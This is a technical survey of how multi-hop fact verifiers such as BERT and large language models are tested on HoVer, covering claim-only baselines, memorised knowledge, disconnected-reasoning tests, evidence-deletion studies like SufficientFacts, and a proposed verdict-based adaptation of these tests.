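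High overlap can also lead a verifier to accept a claim wrongly. The model that Qiu and colleagues trained on unrelated passages answered SUPPORT in 57.4% of cases where the evidence was on topic but insufficient. In a gold-evidence test on HoVer, this tendency would seldom lower a model's score on SUPPORTED claims, because their evidence is complete as well as on topic.

### What the model already knows

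BERT's claim-only score came mostly from training on HoVer's claims, but a large language model may have been trained on the Wikipedia pages for *Shanghai Noon* and Tom Dey many times. It can then judge a claim from memory, without using the gold evidence.

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the claims from HoVer's development set, first alone and then with all the gold sentences. They did not train the models on HoVer, so clues in its wording should matter less.

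| Model | Claim only | With gold evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 63% | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 61% | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 63% | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 63% | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 65% | 1 |

Qwen3-32B gained only one point from the evidence, though the second column alone might suggest that it was the best of the five models at multi-hop reasoning. On FEVEROUS, the same models gained between 14 and 20 points, so they could use evidence when it was better suited to them.

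Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that all five models beat chance without evidence and so must know many of the facts. That conclusion is less certain for HoVer. The development set is evenly balanced, but for four of the five models the reported precision and recall are consistent only if about 41% of the claims were SUPPORTED. With that mix, rejecting every claim would score about 59%, which is better than three of the five claim-only results. The clearest sign of knowledge comes from the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, whose figures do fit a balanced set. It accepted few claims without evidence, but it was right about 70% of those.

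The gains may also be small because the models already knew the answers or because they failed to use the evidence. Failure to use the evidence must explain much of the result, since the best score with gold evidence was 65%, compared with 81.2% for a BERT model trained on the task and 90% for people. Total scores can also hide how many verdicts changed, because the evidence may correct some and spoil others.

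*GraphCheck* tested FLAN-T5-XL on HoVer without documents, and the model's macro F1 was 49.6 for 2-hop claims, 51.5 for 3-hop claims and 48.9 for 4-hop claims. These scores are about what guessing would give, which suggests that the model could recall almost nothing useful about the claims. The paper nonetheless suggests that the model did well on longer claims in open retrieval because it filled gaps in the evidence from memory. That is possible only if the model's knowledge helps when it has part of the evidence but not when it has none.

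Larger models have memorised more facts. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 across nine datasets without any documents, and scored 76.7 on the real-world claims in AVeriTeC. HoVer was not one of the nine. GPT-4.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and its successors have probably memorised more, so a score that BERT could reach only with evidence may soon be no sign that a language model used the evidence.

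### When memory and evidence disagree

If a model's memory and the evidence agree, a right verdict doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers can find out by changing the facts in the evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested this on seven language models, using real-world claims from collections such as PolitiFact and Snopes. They first asked each model for a verdict several times without evidence, to record its initial answer and check whether that answer was stable. They then showed the model evidence that GPT-4o had rewritten to be false if its answer was right, and the real evidence if its answer was wrong.

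On claims they had consistently judged correctly, the models kept between 30% (Llama3-8B) and 72% (DeepSeek-v3) of their correct verdicts after seeing the false evidence. Sun and colleagues count this persistence as a strength, since a fact-checker should not believe everything it reads. In a benchmark like HoVer, where the label depends on the evidence provided, it would be a failure, because the verifier would not be judging the claim against that evidence.

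More surprisingly, when a model had been consistently wrong, real evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases. Memory may not be the only reason, since Llama3-8B changed a stable correct answer 70% of the time when shown false evidence, but a stable wrong one only 31% of the time when shown real evidence. A text rewritten to contradict a claim may do so more plainly than a real source.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on multi-hop problems that require combining a changed fact with facts the model already knows. The models often relied only on their stored knowledge, and further training did not reliably fix this. On a HoVer claim, a model would make the same mistake if it were given evidence that *Shanghai Noon* was someone else's debut and kept reasoning about Tom Dey.

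Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, also conclude that language models rely on memory. Their main reason is that the models often keep their verdicts after the sentences they cited are removed. They also recorded which neurons in a model were most active when it judged claims from evidence and when it judged them from memory, and 73.3% of these neurons were the same. They take the rest as a sign that memory has a separate signal that can compete with the evidence. This is weak support, because the model also receives different text in the two conditions, and that alone would change which neurons are active.

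Other work finds a smaller effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had language models turn structured data into text, using true, false and invented facts. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Those based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones, though the gap was three to four times as large when a different model did the rating. Restating a false fact is easier than reasoning from it, which may explain why the effect is smaller here than in multi-hop problems.

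When a test alters facts, a lower score might mean only that the new text was harder, if the test changed more than the facts. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some earlier studies compared invented documents with a different set of real ones, and that others rewrote passages in ways that could move the evidence or change the reasoning path. A fair comparison uses the same documents with only the facts changed, so that the position of the evidence and the reasoning path stay the same.

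### Whether models take the shortcuts

The strongest reply to all this is that a model may not use a shortcut even when one is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model on such data to teaching a person from examples that contain give-away clues. A person who sees only the clues has to use them, but may still learn to solve the problem properly when shown all of it. Likewise, a claim-only score measures how a model performs when it can read only the claim.

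They tested this on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They selected examples that a simple model, usually one that saw only the second sentence, had got right. They then rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. In one example, the first sentence originally described a girl walking an ox through a green field. The new version had her riding it across the Sahara, which changed "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from contradicted to supported. A model that relied only on the second sentence would keep its old answer and be wrong.

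RoBERTa, which had trained on both sentences, got about 73% of the 300 edited examples from the main dataset right, and about as many of another 300 from a related task. Its accuracy was only 42% on changes from undecided to supported. But overall it clearly used the first sentence, even though the second alone had been enough for 70% accuracy on the original test.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of models on ten datasets and reached a more mixed conclusion. They replaced one part of each input with the same part from another example, chosen at random, and counted how often the model changed its answer. How much models relied on partial inputs depended mainly on the dataset. Accuracy could also be misleading, because GPT-3 became more accurate as it received more worked examples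 but changed its answer less often when text was swapped.

The same test would be easy to run on HoVer. The verifier would be given the evidence for an unrelated claim, and any SUPPORTED verdict should then change. This would expose a verifier that uses only the claim or relies on memorized facts, but one that matches words would still pass, because evidence about a different subject shares few words with the claim.

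Rejecting a claim because of one false detail is good reasoning. A careful person who read that Tom Dey is American would reject the "Danish" claim and move on. But an experimenter would be wrong to count that verdict as a success at combining documents just because HoVer lists two of them. This is also a reason to be wary of HoVer's higher hop counts, since finding a false detail in a 4-hop claim may take no more reading than finding one in a 2-hop claim.

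Srikanth and Rudinger, as well as Elazar and colleagues, test whether a model uses the rest of its input. A verifier can pass that test on multi-hop claims without combining the evidence. If it checks the sentence about the film's debut and the sentence about an American born in 1961 separately, it will respond to a change in either. It will also accept the claim that both sentences describe the same person, without checking that they do.

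## Testing whether a model connects its facts

Researchers in question answering have studied this problem closely, mostly on HotpotQA, whose questions HoVer's workers turned into claims. In 2019, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that cannot connect paragraphs because it reads each of the ten paragraphs supplied with a question separately. It proposes an answer from each paragraph and estimates how likely that paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest estimate.

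This model's answer F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, was 67.08, while the best system in the comparison scored 69.76. People can also do well with part of the evidence. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.06 with one of the two gold paragraphs removed.

When Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, only 27 needed both gold paragraphs. Another 35 would have needed both if the distractors had been better. One of these asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position, so a reader can answer without knowing who played the role.

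Even the 27 questions may not all need two steps in a gold-evidence test. One asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology. It needs two steps because the distractors describe other universities, and a gold-evidence test leaves those distractors out.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence separately. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. For example, one question asks for the head office location of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. A single sentence describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, and it shares so many words with the question that a model can skip the sentence connecting the family to the group.

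They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. A model that saw only the question and options scored 68.0%, while two models that also read the text scored 70.0% and 68.8%. The wrong options were random names from the documents, which made them easier to rule out. Still, a verifier chooses between only two labels, so a high score could be even less informative.

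### Keeping the supporting facts apart

These models prove that shortcuts exist, but an ordinary model that sees all the paragraphs together might not use them. Trivedi and colleagues designed a test in 2020 that works on any model, provided that annotators have marked the supporting facts. It measures disconnected reasoning, in which a model handles parts of the evidence separately and merges the results trivially. The test has four steps:

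1. Divide the supporting facts into two groups, with at least one fact in each.
2. Run the model twice, each time with one of the groups missing. The distractors stay in.
3. Merge the two outputs by a rule that involves no reasoning. For answers, keep the one in which the model has more confidence. For lists of supporting facts, combine the lists.
4. Compare the merged output with the right one.

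In symbols, let *F* be the supporting facts for a question *Q*, *C* the whole context and *M* the model. The model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning if *F* can be split into two non-empty groups *F*₁ and *F*₂, with no fact in both, such that:

merge( *M*(*Q*, *C* without *F*₂), *M*(*Q*, *C* without *F*₁) ) = the right output

Take the question about the country that became independent when the Cold War began. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. A model that never compares the years might behave as follows (the confidence figures are made up):

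| Run | Missing fact | Answer | Confidence | Supporting fact chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Start of the Cold War | India | 0.8 | India's independence |
| Second | India's independence | A wrong country | 0.3 | Start of the Cold War |
| Merged | – | India | – | Both |

The merged answer is right, and so is the merged list of facts, although the model never had both facts at once.

A set of *n* facts can be split into two groups in 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 ways, which gives one split for two facts, three for three and seven for four. Trivedi and colleagues count a model as disconnected if it succeeds on any split. A model might connect the first two facts but ignore their link to the third, and only a split at that link would reveal this failure.

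Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 language model trained on HotpotQA. Its answer F1 was 71.9, but only 17.5 of those points depended on having the facts together. A much simpler, older network earned about as many such points, so XLNet's higher total came mainly from better disconnected reasoning. As a check, they also tested a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, and the test correctly attributed nearly all of its score to disconnected reasoning.

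Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, repeated the test on four models, including BERT and a higher-scoring XLNet. The models' answer F1 scores were between 71.7 and 76.2, and between 26 and 27 points of each score depended on having the facts together. They then tried to train the models to rely less on disconnected facts by estimating what each could predict from partial evidence and separating that from the effect of the full evidence. For one model, the part of the score that didn't depend on having the facts together fell from 47.0 to 41.1, while the total fell from 73.3 to 70.9. For another, that part rose. The method worked better for identifying supporting facts than for answers.

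The 17.5 points may understate how much of XLNet's score came from connecting facts, because XLNet had to give an answer in every run. Even a model that compares the years when it can would probably guess India if the Cold War sentence were missing, since no other country's independence is mentioned. The remaining 54.4 points therefore show how much XLNet could score with the facts apart, which may be more than it scored by disconnected reasoning when it had them together.

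### Contexts with a fact missing

The second method in the 2020 paper requires the model to judge whether its context is sufficient to answer the question. Trivedi and colleagues turned each HotpotQA question into three versions, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that are each missing one of them. They also removed a random distractor paragraph from the complete version so that the model could not identify it by length. The model gets credit for its answer only if it judges all three contexts correctly.

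Without the Cold War sentence, a model that doesn't connect its facts may instead use a sentence about another war, which began in 1950. It then has the start of a war and a country's independence, so it labels the context sufficient. A model that compares the years would detect that 1950 and 1947 do not match.

To measure how well disconnected reasoning could perform on each version of the dataset, the team trained XLNet on contexts that kept the supporting facts apart. It reached an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the transformed ones. The transformation therefore made disconnected reasoning much less effective, though it still achieved a substantial score.

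A score that requires three correct judgements might fall simply because it requires three. To check this, the team made three copies of each question, each keeping all the supporting paragraphs but leaving out a different distractor, and required the right output on all three. Scores barely changed. Some contexts labelled "insufficient" might also have contained the missing information elsewhere, but in 115 checks, annotators found only two distractors that could replace a supporting paragraph. The team estimated that this would lower a person's score by about 6 points, compared with the model's observed drop of about 18.

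### Building questions that need every step

*MuSiQue* (2021) applies the same concern when the questions are written. In each of its roughly 25,000 questions, the answer to one step supplies a name in a later one. For every such link, Trivedi and colleagues wanted the later step to be unanswerable without that name. For every step, they also wanted the paragraphs to be necessary:

- *M*(later step with the name blanked out, *C*) ≠ its answer
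- *M*(any step, no context) ≠ its answer

Here *M* is a strong trained model. One HotpotQA question that would fail the first condition is which satirical novel the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. Kurt Vonnegut wrote that book, but the supplied paragraphs describe only one person as best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the novel's title without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

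Only 26.5% of the later steps passed this filter, compared with 74.5% of the first steps. For simplicity, the team applied the second condition only to first steps. They also avoided splitting related questions between the training and test data, and took the distractors from paragraphs that could have been gold evidence for other questions. A newer model trained to do as well as possible by disconnected reasoning had an answer F1 of 68.8 on HotpotQA, 63.4 on the similar 2WikiMultihopQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue.

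A second version of MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, whose paragraphs don't contain the answer to one of the steps. A model scores only if it recognises which of the two it can answer. Under this rule, the score of a model that reads a single paragraph fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the score of the best model that reads several fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

Results on MuSiQue may also help explain BERT's nearly constant accuracy on HoVer with gold evidence. One model tested on MuSiQue answers each step in turn and passes the result on. Its answer F1 fell from 57.9 on 2-hop questions to 47.9 on 3-hop and 28.1 on 4-hop, as one would expect if errors compound. Another model, which reads everything at once and answers directly, scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. Trivedi and colleagues point out that if a model jumps to the last step, its chance of success does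 not shrink as steps are added.

### What newer language models do

Current models can still answer many of these questions without part of the evidence. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on questions that each model had already answered correctly, removing one piece of supporting evidence at a time. On average, this stopped the model from answering correctly in only 16.6% of cases on HotpotQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue.

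The HotpotQA figure of 16.6% is too low to be explained by skipped steps alone. Suppose a model skips the first of two facts and reads the answer from the second. Removing the first would change nothing, but removing the second would make it lose the answer, so its rate would be 50%. Since the actual rate was much lower, the models must often have kept the right answer without the sentences meant to supply it. They may have remembered it, guessed it or found it elsewhere in the context.

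Tao and colleagues then rewrote MuSiQue questions in stages. The table gives the averages for the three models on a sample of 73.

| Version | Accuracy with all evidence | Right answers lost when one piece is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names, some facts split into two | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, with false trails added | 82.8% | 91.3% |

A false trail leads to a complete but wrong answer. In one example, the question is which museum displays a manuscript by a man's son, and the false trail leads to a manuscript by the man's nephew in a different museum. Because the text now mentions two museums, a model can no longer answer by picking the only one.

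Even with false trails, the models answered 82.8% of the questions correctly, and nearly every piece of evidence mattered. They can evidently connect facts when they can hardly answer a question any other way. Six older models, including GPT-4o, fell from an average of 65.5% on the original MuSiQue questions to 19.5% on the final version. The original questions made the gap between the two groups look much smaller than it is.

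*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) also provides evidence that models use several facts. When the supporting documents were in different places in a long context, performance fell to the level of the document that was hardest for the model to find. That would be surprising if models usually needed only one of the documents. Models that reasoned at length before answering did as well when distractors were added to the gold evidence as they did with gold evidence alone.

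A verifier may work out which facts it needs to connect to check a claim and still fail to reach the right answer. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), larger Qwen3 models were better at setting out which steps of a MuSiQue question depend on which. Their score on this task rose from 0.809 with 8 billion parameters to 0.985 with 32 billion, although a formatting problem accounts for much of the smaller model's deficit. Answer F1 fell from 0.504 to 0.419.

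### Adapting the test to two verdicts

No one seems to have published a version of the 2020 test that applies to verdicts. The closest work is probably *Causal Walk*, which, according to *Enhancing Multi-Hop Fact Verification with Structured Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), investigates shortcut paths in multi-hop fact verification. The adaptation below is this report's own proposal and appears to be untested on a real verifier.

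The first obstacle is luck. A model that guesses at random will seldom hit on "India", but it will hit on the right verdict half the time. Counting success on any split makes this much worse. If the merged verdict for each split is an independent coin flip, the chance that at least one of *m* splits gives the right verdict is 1 − (1/2)^*m*:

| Supporting facts | Splits | Coin flips counted as disconnected reasoning |
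|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 99.2% |

On the 4-hop claims of Jiang and colleagues, the test would condemn almost any verifier.

Unsupported claims cause a second problem. A perfect verifier accepts a claim only when the evidence establishes all of it, so when given half the evidence, it rejects every claim that needs the other half. The merged verdict is then NOT-SUPPORTED, which is right for every unsupported claim. Counting right verdicts would therefore class this verifier as disconnected on the unsupported half of a balanced dataset.

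Both problems go away if the test measures how well the merged verdicts separate the two kinds of claim. Let *J* be the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts minus the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. Then:

disconnected share = *J* with the facts apart / *J* with all the facts

Random guessing and giving every claim the same verdict both yield a *J* of 0. The perfect verifier also has a *J* of 0 when the facts are kept apart, because it rejects every claim. Its disconnected share is therefore 0, as it should be.

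On a balanced dataset, *J* is twice the accuracy minus 1, so BERT's 81.2% accuracy on HoVer with gold evidence gives a *J* of 0.624. If its merged verdicts were right for 70% of claims, their *J* would be 0.40, and the disconnected share would be 0.40/0.624, or 64%. Dividing the raw accuracies would give 86%, but most of that would be due to chance.

For claims with more than two facts, *J* should be calculated over the whole dataset for one kind of split at a time, such as separating the middle document of a 3-hop chain from the two ends, and the highest share reported. This still tests every kind of split, but lucky guesses on individual claims largely cancel out before the highest share is chosen. A claim-only run is still necessary, because clues in the claim's wording will raise *J* even when neither half of the evidence helps.

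The test would still miss one kind of verifier that doesn't connect its facts. A two-fact version of the Ford Fusion claim is that the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year drives a Fusion. A verifier that checks the parts separately would reject this claim when given only the season's page, which doesn't mention a Ford, and again when given only Patrick Carpentier's page, which doesn't mention the rookie award. The merged verdict would be wrong, so the verifier would appear to connect its facts. But even with both pages, it would never check that the rookie and the driver are the same man.

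A single label cannot show which parts of a claim a verifier has confirmed, so the verifier should judge each condition in the claim. The merged verdict should be SUPPORTED if the two runs together confirm every condition. A verifier that checks parts separately will confirm a rookie in one run and a Ford driver in the other, so its merged verdict will reveal that it did not connect them. One that keeps track of identities cannot confirm from Carpentier's page alone that the *rookie* drives a Fusion. The same formula then gives the disconnected share. This version suits language models better than BERT, which was trained to give one label. Its results may depend on how the experimenter divides the claim.

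### Objections to the test

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts. A model that remembers when the Cold War began can compare the years even when the sentence giving that date is missing. The test counts its answer as disconnected, although the model has connected two facts. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* has a similar problem because it classes a right answer as a shortcut if the model took fewer steps than the annotation lists, even when every step is correct.

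Memory can also let a model skip the intermediate facts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason in several steps, describes "shortcut neurons" that link the first and last entities of a chain directly. A model using such a link has not connected the facts, and the test cannot distinguish it from the model that remembered a date. Invented names remove most of both effects. In the REALHOP experiment, they helped raise the share of removals after which the model lost the answer from 23.3% to 57.9%, though splitting some of the facts in two may have contributed. The other 42% of removals still had no effect, so memory was probably not the only reason that evidence seemed unnecessary.

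Another objection is that a model may do badly on a shortened context because it has never seen one like it. The test would then overstate how much the model connects facts, because it counts every point lost when the facts are separated as evidence of connection. XLNet's 17.5 points could therefore be too high. Trivedi and colleagues checked this by briefly training the model on 1% and then 5% of the shortened examples, and the results hardly changed. Tao and colleagues instead removed background text of similar length. Average accuracy on MuSiQue was 87.3% with that text removed and 87.4% with nothing removed.

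The objection is stronger when a verifier receives only gold sentences. Removing half the evidence for a 2-hop claim may leave a single sentence, and a verifier trained on HoVer may associate short evidence with SUPPORTED. Putting other text in place of what was removed would avoid this. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) replaces a supporting passage with an irrelevant one, while *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses the most similar incorrect passage. A similar passage works better for verdicts because a verifier could spot an irrelevant one without checking whether the facts fit together.

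Finally, a model can pass without combining the facts in any meaningful way, as Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge. To include their single-paragraph XLNet in the sufficiency test, they had it call the context sufficient if at least two paragraphs looked relevant. Its answer F1 fell from 67.4 to 44.1, but that is still high for a model that judges sufficiency only by counting relevant paragraphs. A verifier that checks the parts of a claim separately could pass in the same way, because it would detect when removing a fact left one part without a match.

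## Removing or altering evidence to see whether the verdict changes

A simpler test, which works directly on verdicts, is to delete a supporting sentence and run the verifier again. If a SUPPORTED claim needs every one of its supporting sentences, the rest of the evidence no longer establishes it, and the right verdict becomes NOT-SUPPORTED. For a claim *c* with evidence *E*, a verifier *V* should behave like this for every needed sentence *e*:

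- *V*(*c*, *E*) = SUPPORTED
- *V*(*c*, *E* without *e*) = NOT-SUPPORTED

The 3-hop Ford Fusion claim allows three such deletions. Without the page on the 1997 CART season, nothing identifies the rookie. Without Patrick Carpentier's page, nothing connects him to the car, and without the car's page, the model year is missing. A verifier that still answers SUPPORTED after one of these deletions can reach that verdict without the missing fact, so its original verdict doesn't show that it combined all three facts.

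An unchanged verdict after deletion can reveal that a verifier ignores evidence. But a changed verdict doesn't prove that the verifier combines the pieces of evidence, because one that checks each part of a claim separately will also change its verdict.

### Deleting sentences from HoVer

Atanasova and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. They trained each model on HoVer's claims with gold evidence. They then took supported development claims that all three models had judged correctly and used a program to delete a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date or a subordinate clause, from the evidence. They did the same with FEVER. With VitaminC, they deleted only phrases because the evidence for each claim is a single sentence.

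The sample of HoVer sentence deletions had 200 cases in which all three models still accepted the claim, 200 in which all three rejected it and 200 in which the models disagreed. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough, without using their own knowledge. Their agreement was 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, compared with 0.63 for HoVer's original labels.

| After the deletion | Deleted sentence was needed | It was irrelevant | Other evidence repeated it |
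|---|---|---|---|
| All three models accepted the claim | 156 | 32 | 12 |
| The models disagreed | 192 | 7 | 1 |
| All three models rejected the claim | 195 | 4 | 1 |

When all three models classified the remaining evidence as sufficient, the annotators disagreed with them in 156 of 200 cases. One HoVer claim in the study is that Louis Harold Gray, William Lawrence Bragg and a man knighted in 1920 developed the Bragg–Gray cavity theory. The remaining evidence covered only William Henry Bragg's knighthood, not the theory, but RoBERTa still predicted SUPPORTED.

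Atanasova and colleagues chose the 156 cases by how the models had responded, and they do not report how common each response was, so the cases do not show that the models miss 78% of deletions. If all three models had kept accepting the claim after 10% of all deletions, all three would have missed the loss of a needed sentence in about 8% of all deletions. If they had kept accepting it after half, the figure would be 39%.

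The corresponding number for FEVER was 119 of 200. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that HoVer is harder because its claims require reasoning across sentences. HoVer may also be harder because its sentences are more often necessary. Across all three groups, annotators judged 90% of the deleted HoVer sentences necessary, compared with 72% for FEVER, so a model that still accepts a HoVer claim after a deletion is more likely to be wrong.

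Deleting phrases had less effect, because many phrases were unimportant. Annotators disagreed in 55 of the 200 HoVer cases in which all three models still accepted the claim. Across the three datasets, the models detected missing dates most often (63% of cases) and missing adverbs least often (21%).

### Training with removed evidence

Atanasova and colleagues published the annotated cases as a test set called SufficientFacts. The table gives macro F1 on HoVer's ordinary development claims and on the altered HoVer cases, before and after further training with removed evidence.

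| Model | Ordinary claims, before | Altered cases, before | Ordinary claims, after | Altered cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.8 | 58.2 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa | 83.4 | 64.8 | 83.7 | 77.1 |
| ALBERT | 76.9 | 66.3 | 79.4 | 76.1 |

ALBERT performed worst of the three models with complete evidence but best when some evidence was missing, which a ranking based on gold evidence would not show. It was also the most likely to reject a claim when the remaining evidence was still sufficient, so part of its advantage may be a general tendency to reject.

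The evidence was insufficient in 948 of the 1,200 altered HoVer cases, so rejecting every claim would give a macro F1 of 44, and accepting every claim would give 17. The models did better than either, but two thirds of the cases were chosen so that all three models had given the same verdict. We can therefore conclude from the scores that the problem exists, but not how often it would occur if deletions were chosen at random.

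To create the extra training examples, the team deleted parts of the evidence for training claims. If two of the models judged a shortened version insufficient, the team labelled it NOT-SUPPORTED and used it to train the third. They also added a distracting sentence to the full evidence and kept the original label, so that the models would not learn to reject anything unfamiliar.

This method creates training examples only from gaps that two models have already detected, so it leaves out the gaps that all of them miss. That may be why RoBERTa still accepted the Bragg–Gray claim after the extra training.

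The training also reduced the models' reliance on the claim's wording. Given no evidence, the original BERT accepted 36% of the HoVer claims in the altered set, RoBERTa 23% and ALBERT 14%. After the training, all three accepted fewer than 1%. Their scores on ordinary claims rose by only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Such small gains would be expected if the models had learned to look for missing parts rather than to connect facts, but tests with complete evidence would reveal little of any improvement in spotting gaps.

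Atanasova and colleagues also gave the models evidence that belonged to a different claim but shared words with the one being tested. Before the extra training, BERT rejected 97.3% of these HoVer claims, ALBERT 97.7% and RoBERTa 78.6%. Half of the claims were already unsupported, which makes the task easier. The two tests seem to measure different abilities, since BERT almost always rejected the wrong evidence but did worst of the three when the right evidence was incomplete.

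### Empty evidence and missing hops

Qiu and colleagues studied this difference by varying the examples of insufficient evidence used in training. In one HoVer experiment, they trained a model on examples whose evidence was just a fixed marker indicating that there was none, and another on examples with one supporting fact removed. The table gives F1 for the "not enough information" label.

| Insufficient examples in training | Tested on empty evidence | Tested with a missing hop |
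|---|---|---|
| Empty evidence | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| One supporting fact removed | 0.973 | 0.835 |

When a hop was missing, the model trained on empty evidence never recognised that the evidence was insufficient. It answered SUPPORT in 43.1% of these cases, and so must have answered REFUTE in the other 56.9%. Under HoVer's merged label, every one of those REFUTE answers would have counted as correct. For example, the model accepted with 98% confidence that the rugby player Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup, although one of the supporting facts for that claim was missing.

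The model trained on missing hops did much better, recognising 75.6% of them and accepting the claim in only 9.7% of cases. It also handled empty evidence almost perfectly, despite having no training on it.

This HoVer experiment is a small addition to a study of scientific claims. Qiu and colleagues did not have people check that the shortened evidence was insufficient, and they do not name the HoVer model or explain how they turned HoVer's two labels into three. The fall from 1.000 to 0.000 is also extreme by design, since HoVer's own unsupported claims come with real sentences. On FEVER, a simple model based on word counts produced the same two scores when the related passages it was tested on resembled the claim, so a model evidently doesn't need to understand evidence to score perfectly when the evidence is empty.

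Qiu and colleagues tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, only on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The "paired" column below comes from 114 claims that the model saw twice, once with evidence that settled the claim and once with evidence that did not. It had to judge both versions correctly.

| Insufficient examples in further training | F1, empty evidence | F1, related but insufficient evidence | Recognised among 54 cases checked by people | Paired |
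|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Empty evidence only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% | 12.6% |
| Related but insufficient evidence | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Mixture of five kinds | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% | 65.4% |

Training on only 831 examples left Qwen almost unable to recognize when related evidence was insufficient. This suggests that a language model can lose an ability it already has if its training examples make insufficiency too easy to spot, although these results do not measure multi-hop reasoning.

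The first row also shows that a model can do well on deletion tests while overusing the "insufficient" verdict. Before further training, Qwen recognised 96.3% of the insufficient cases, but it gave that verdict for 45.3% of the main test examples, although the correct share was 34.5%. It scored 53.5% on the paired test, which also requires the right verdict when the evidence is sufficient.

### Removing the sentences a model cites

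The sentences that annotators marked as evidence may not be the ones a model used. Deng and colleagues therefore had language models cite the sentences behind each verdict, deleted those sentences and asked for a new verdict. They repeated this four times on FEVER claims labelled supported or refuted. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone, so a larger drop in accuracy is better in this table.

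| Verifier | Accuracy with all sentences | Share of that accuracy lost after one removal | Lost after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary further training | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with removed evidence | 95.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

Ordinary training gave Llama the highest accuracy in the table but made its verdicts almost independent of the sentences it cited. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have chosen that version. The verdicts may have depended so little on the cited sentences partly because Deng and colleagues left claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO out of the data, so ordinary training included no examples where that was the right answer.

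For the last row, they trained the model on each claim twice, once with all the sentences and once with the gold evidence removed and "not enough information" as the right answer. The effect carried over to three other datasets, where the model lost 92% to 96% of its accuracy after one removal. They report that this improvement did not reduce fact-checking accuracy. That is true compared with the original Llama, but on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, the model scored 74.9%, while ordinary training gave 84.5%.

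This method is less suited to multi-hop claims because it removes all the gold evidence at once. A model could learn to detect when no useful evidence is left without learning to detect when one of three facts is missing. Results from Qiu and colleagues suggest that the easier skill may not transfer to the harder one.

A model can also reasonably keep its verdict after a deletion. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle a claim but didn't mark every sentence that would settle it, so another sentence on the page may be just as good. Deng and colleagues had three language models look for such sentences before creating the training examples. In the test, the repeated deletions should remove most of these alternatives, but only if the model cites them.

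### Reasoning models and missing facts

No one seems to have published a test of whether deleting evidence changes the verdicts on HoVer of the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering. The closest results come from question answering, where Tao and colleagues found that recent models usually kept a correct answer after a supporting fact was removed.

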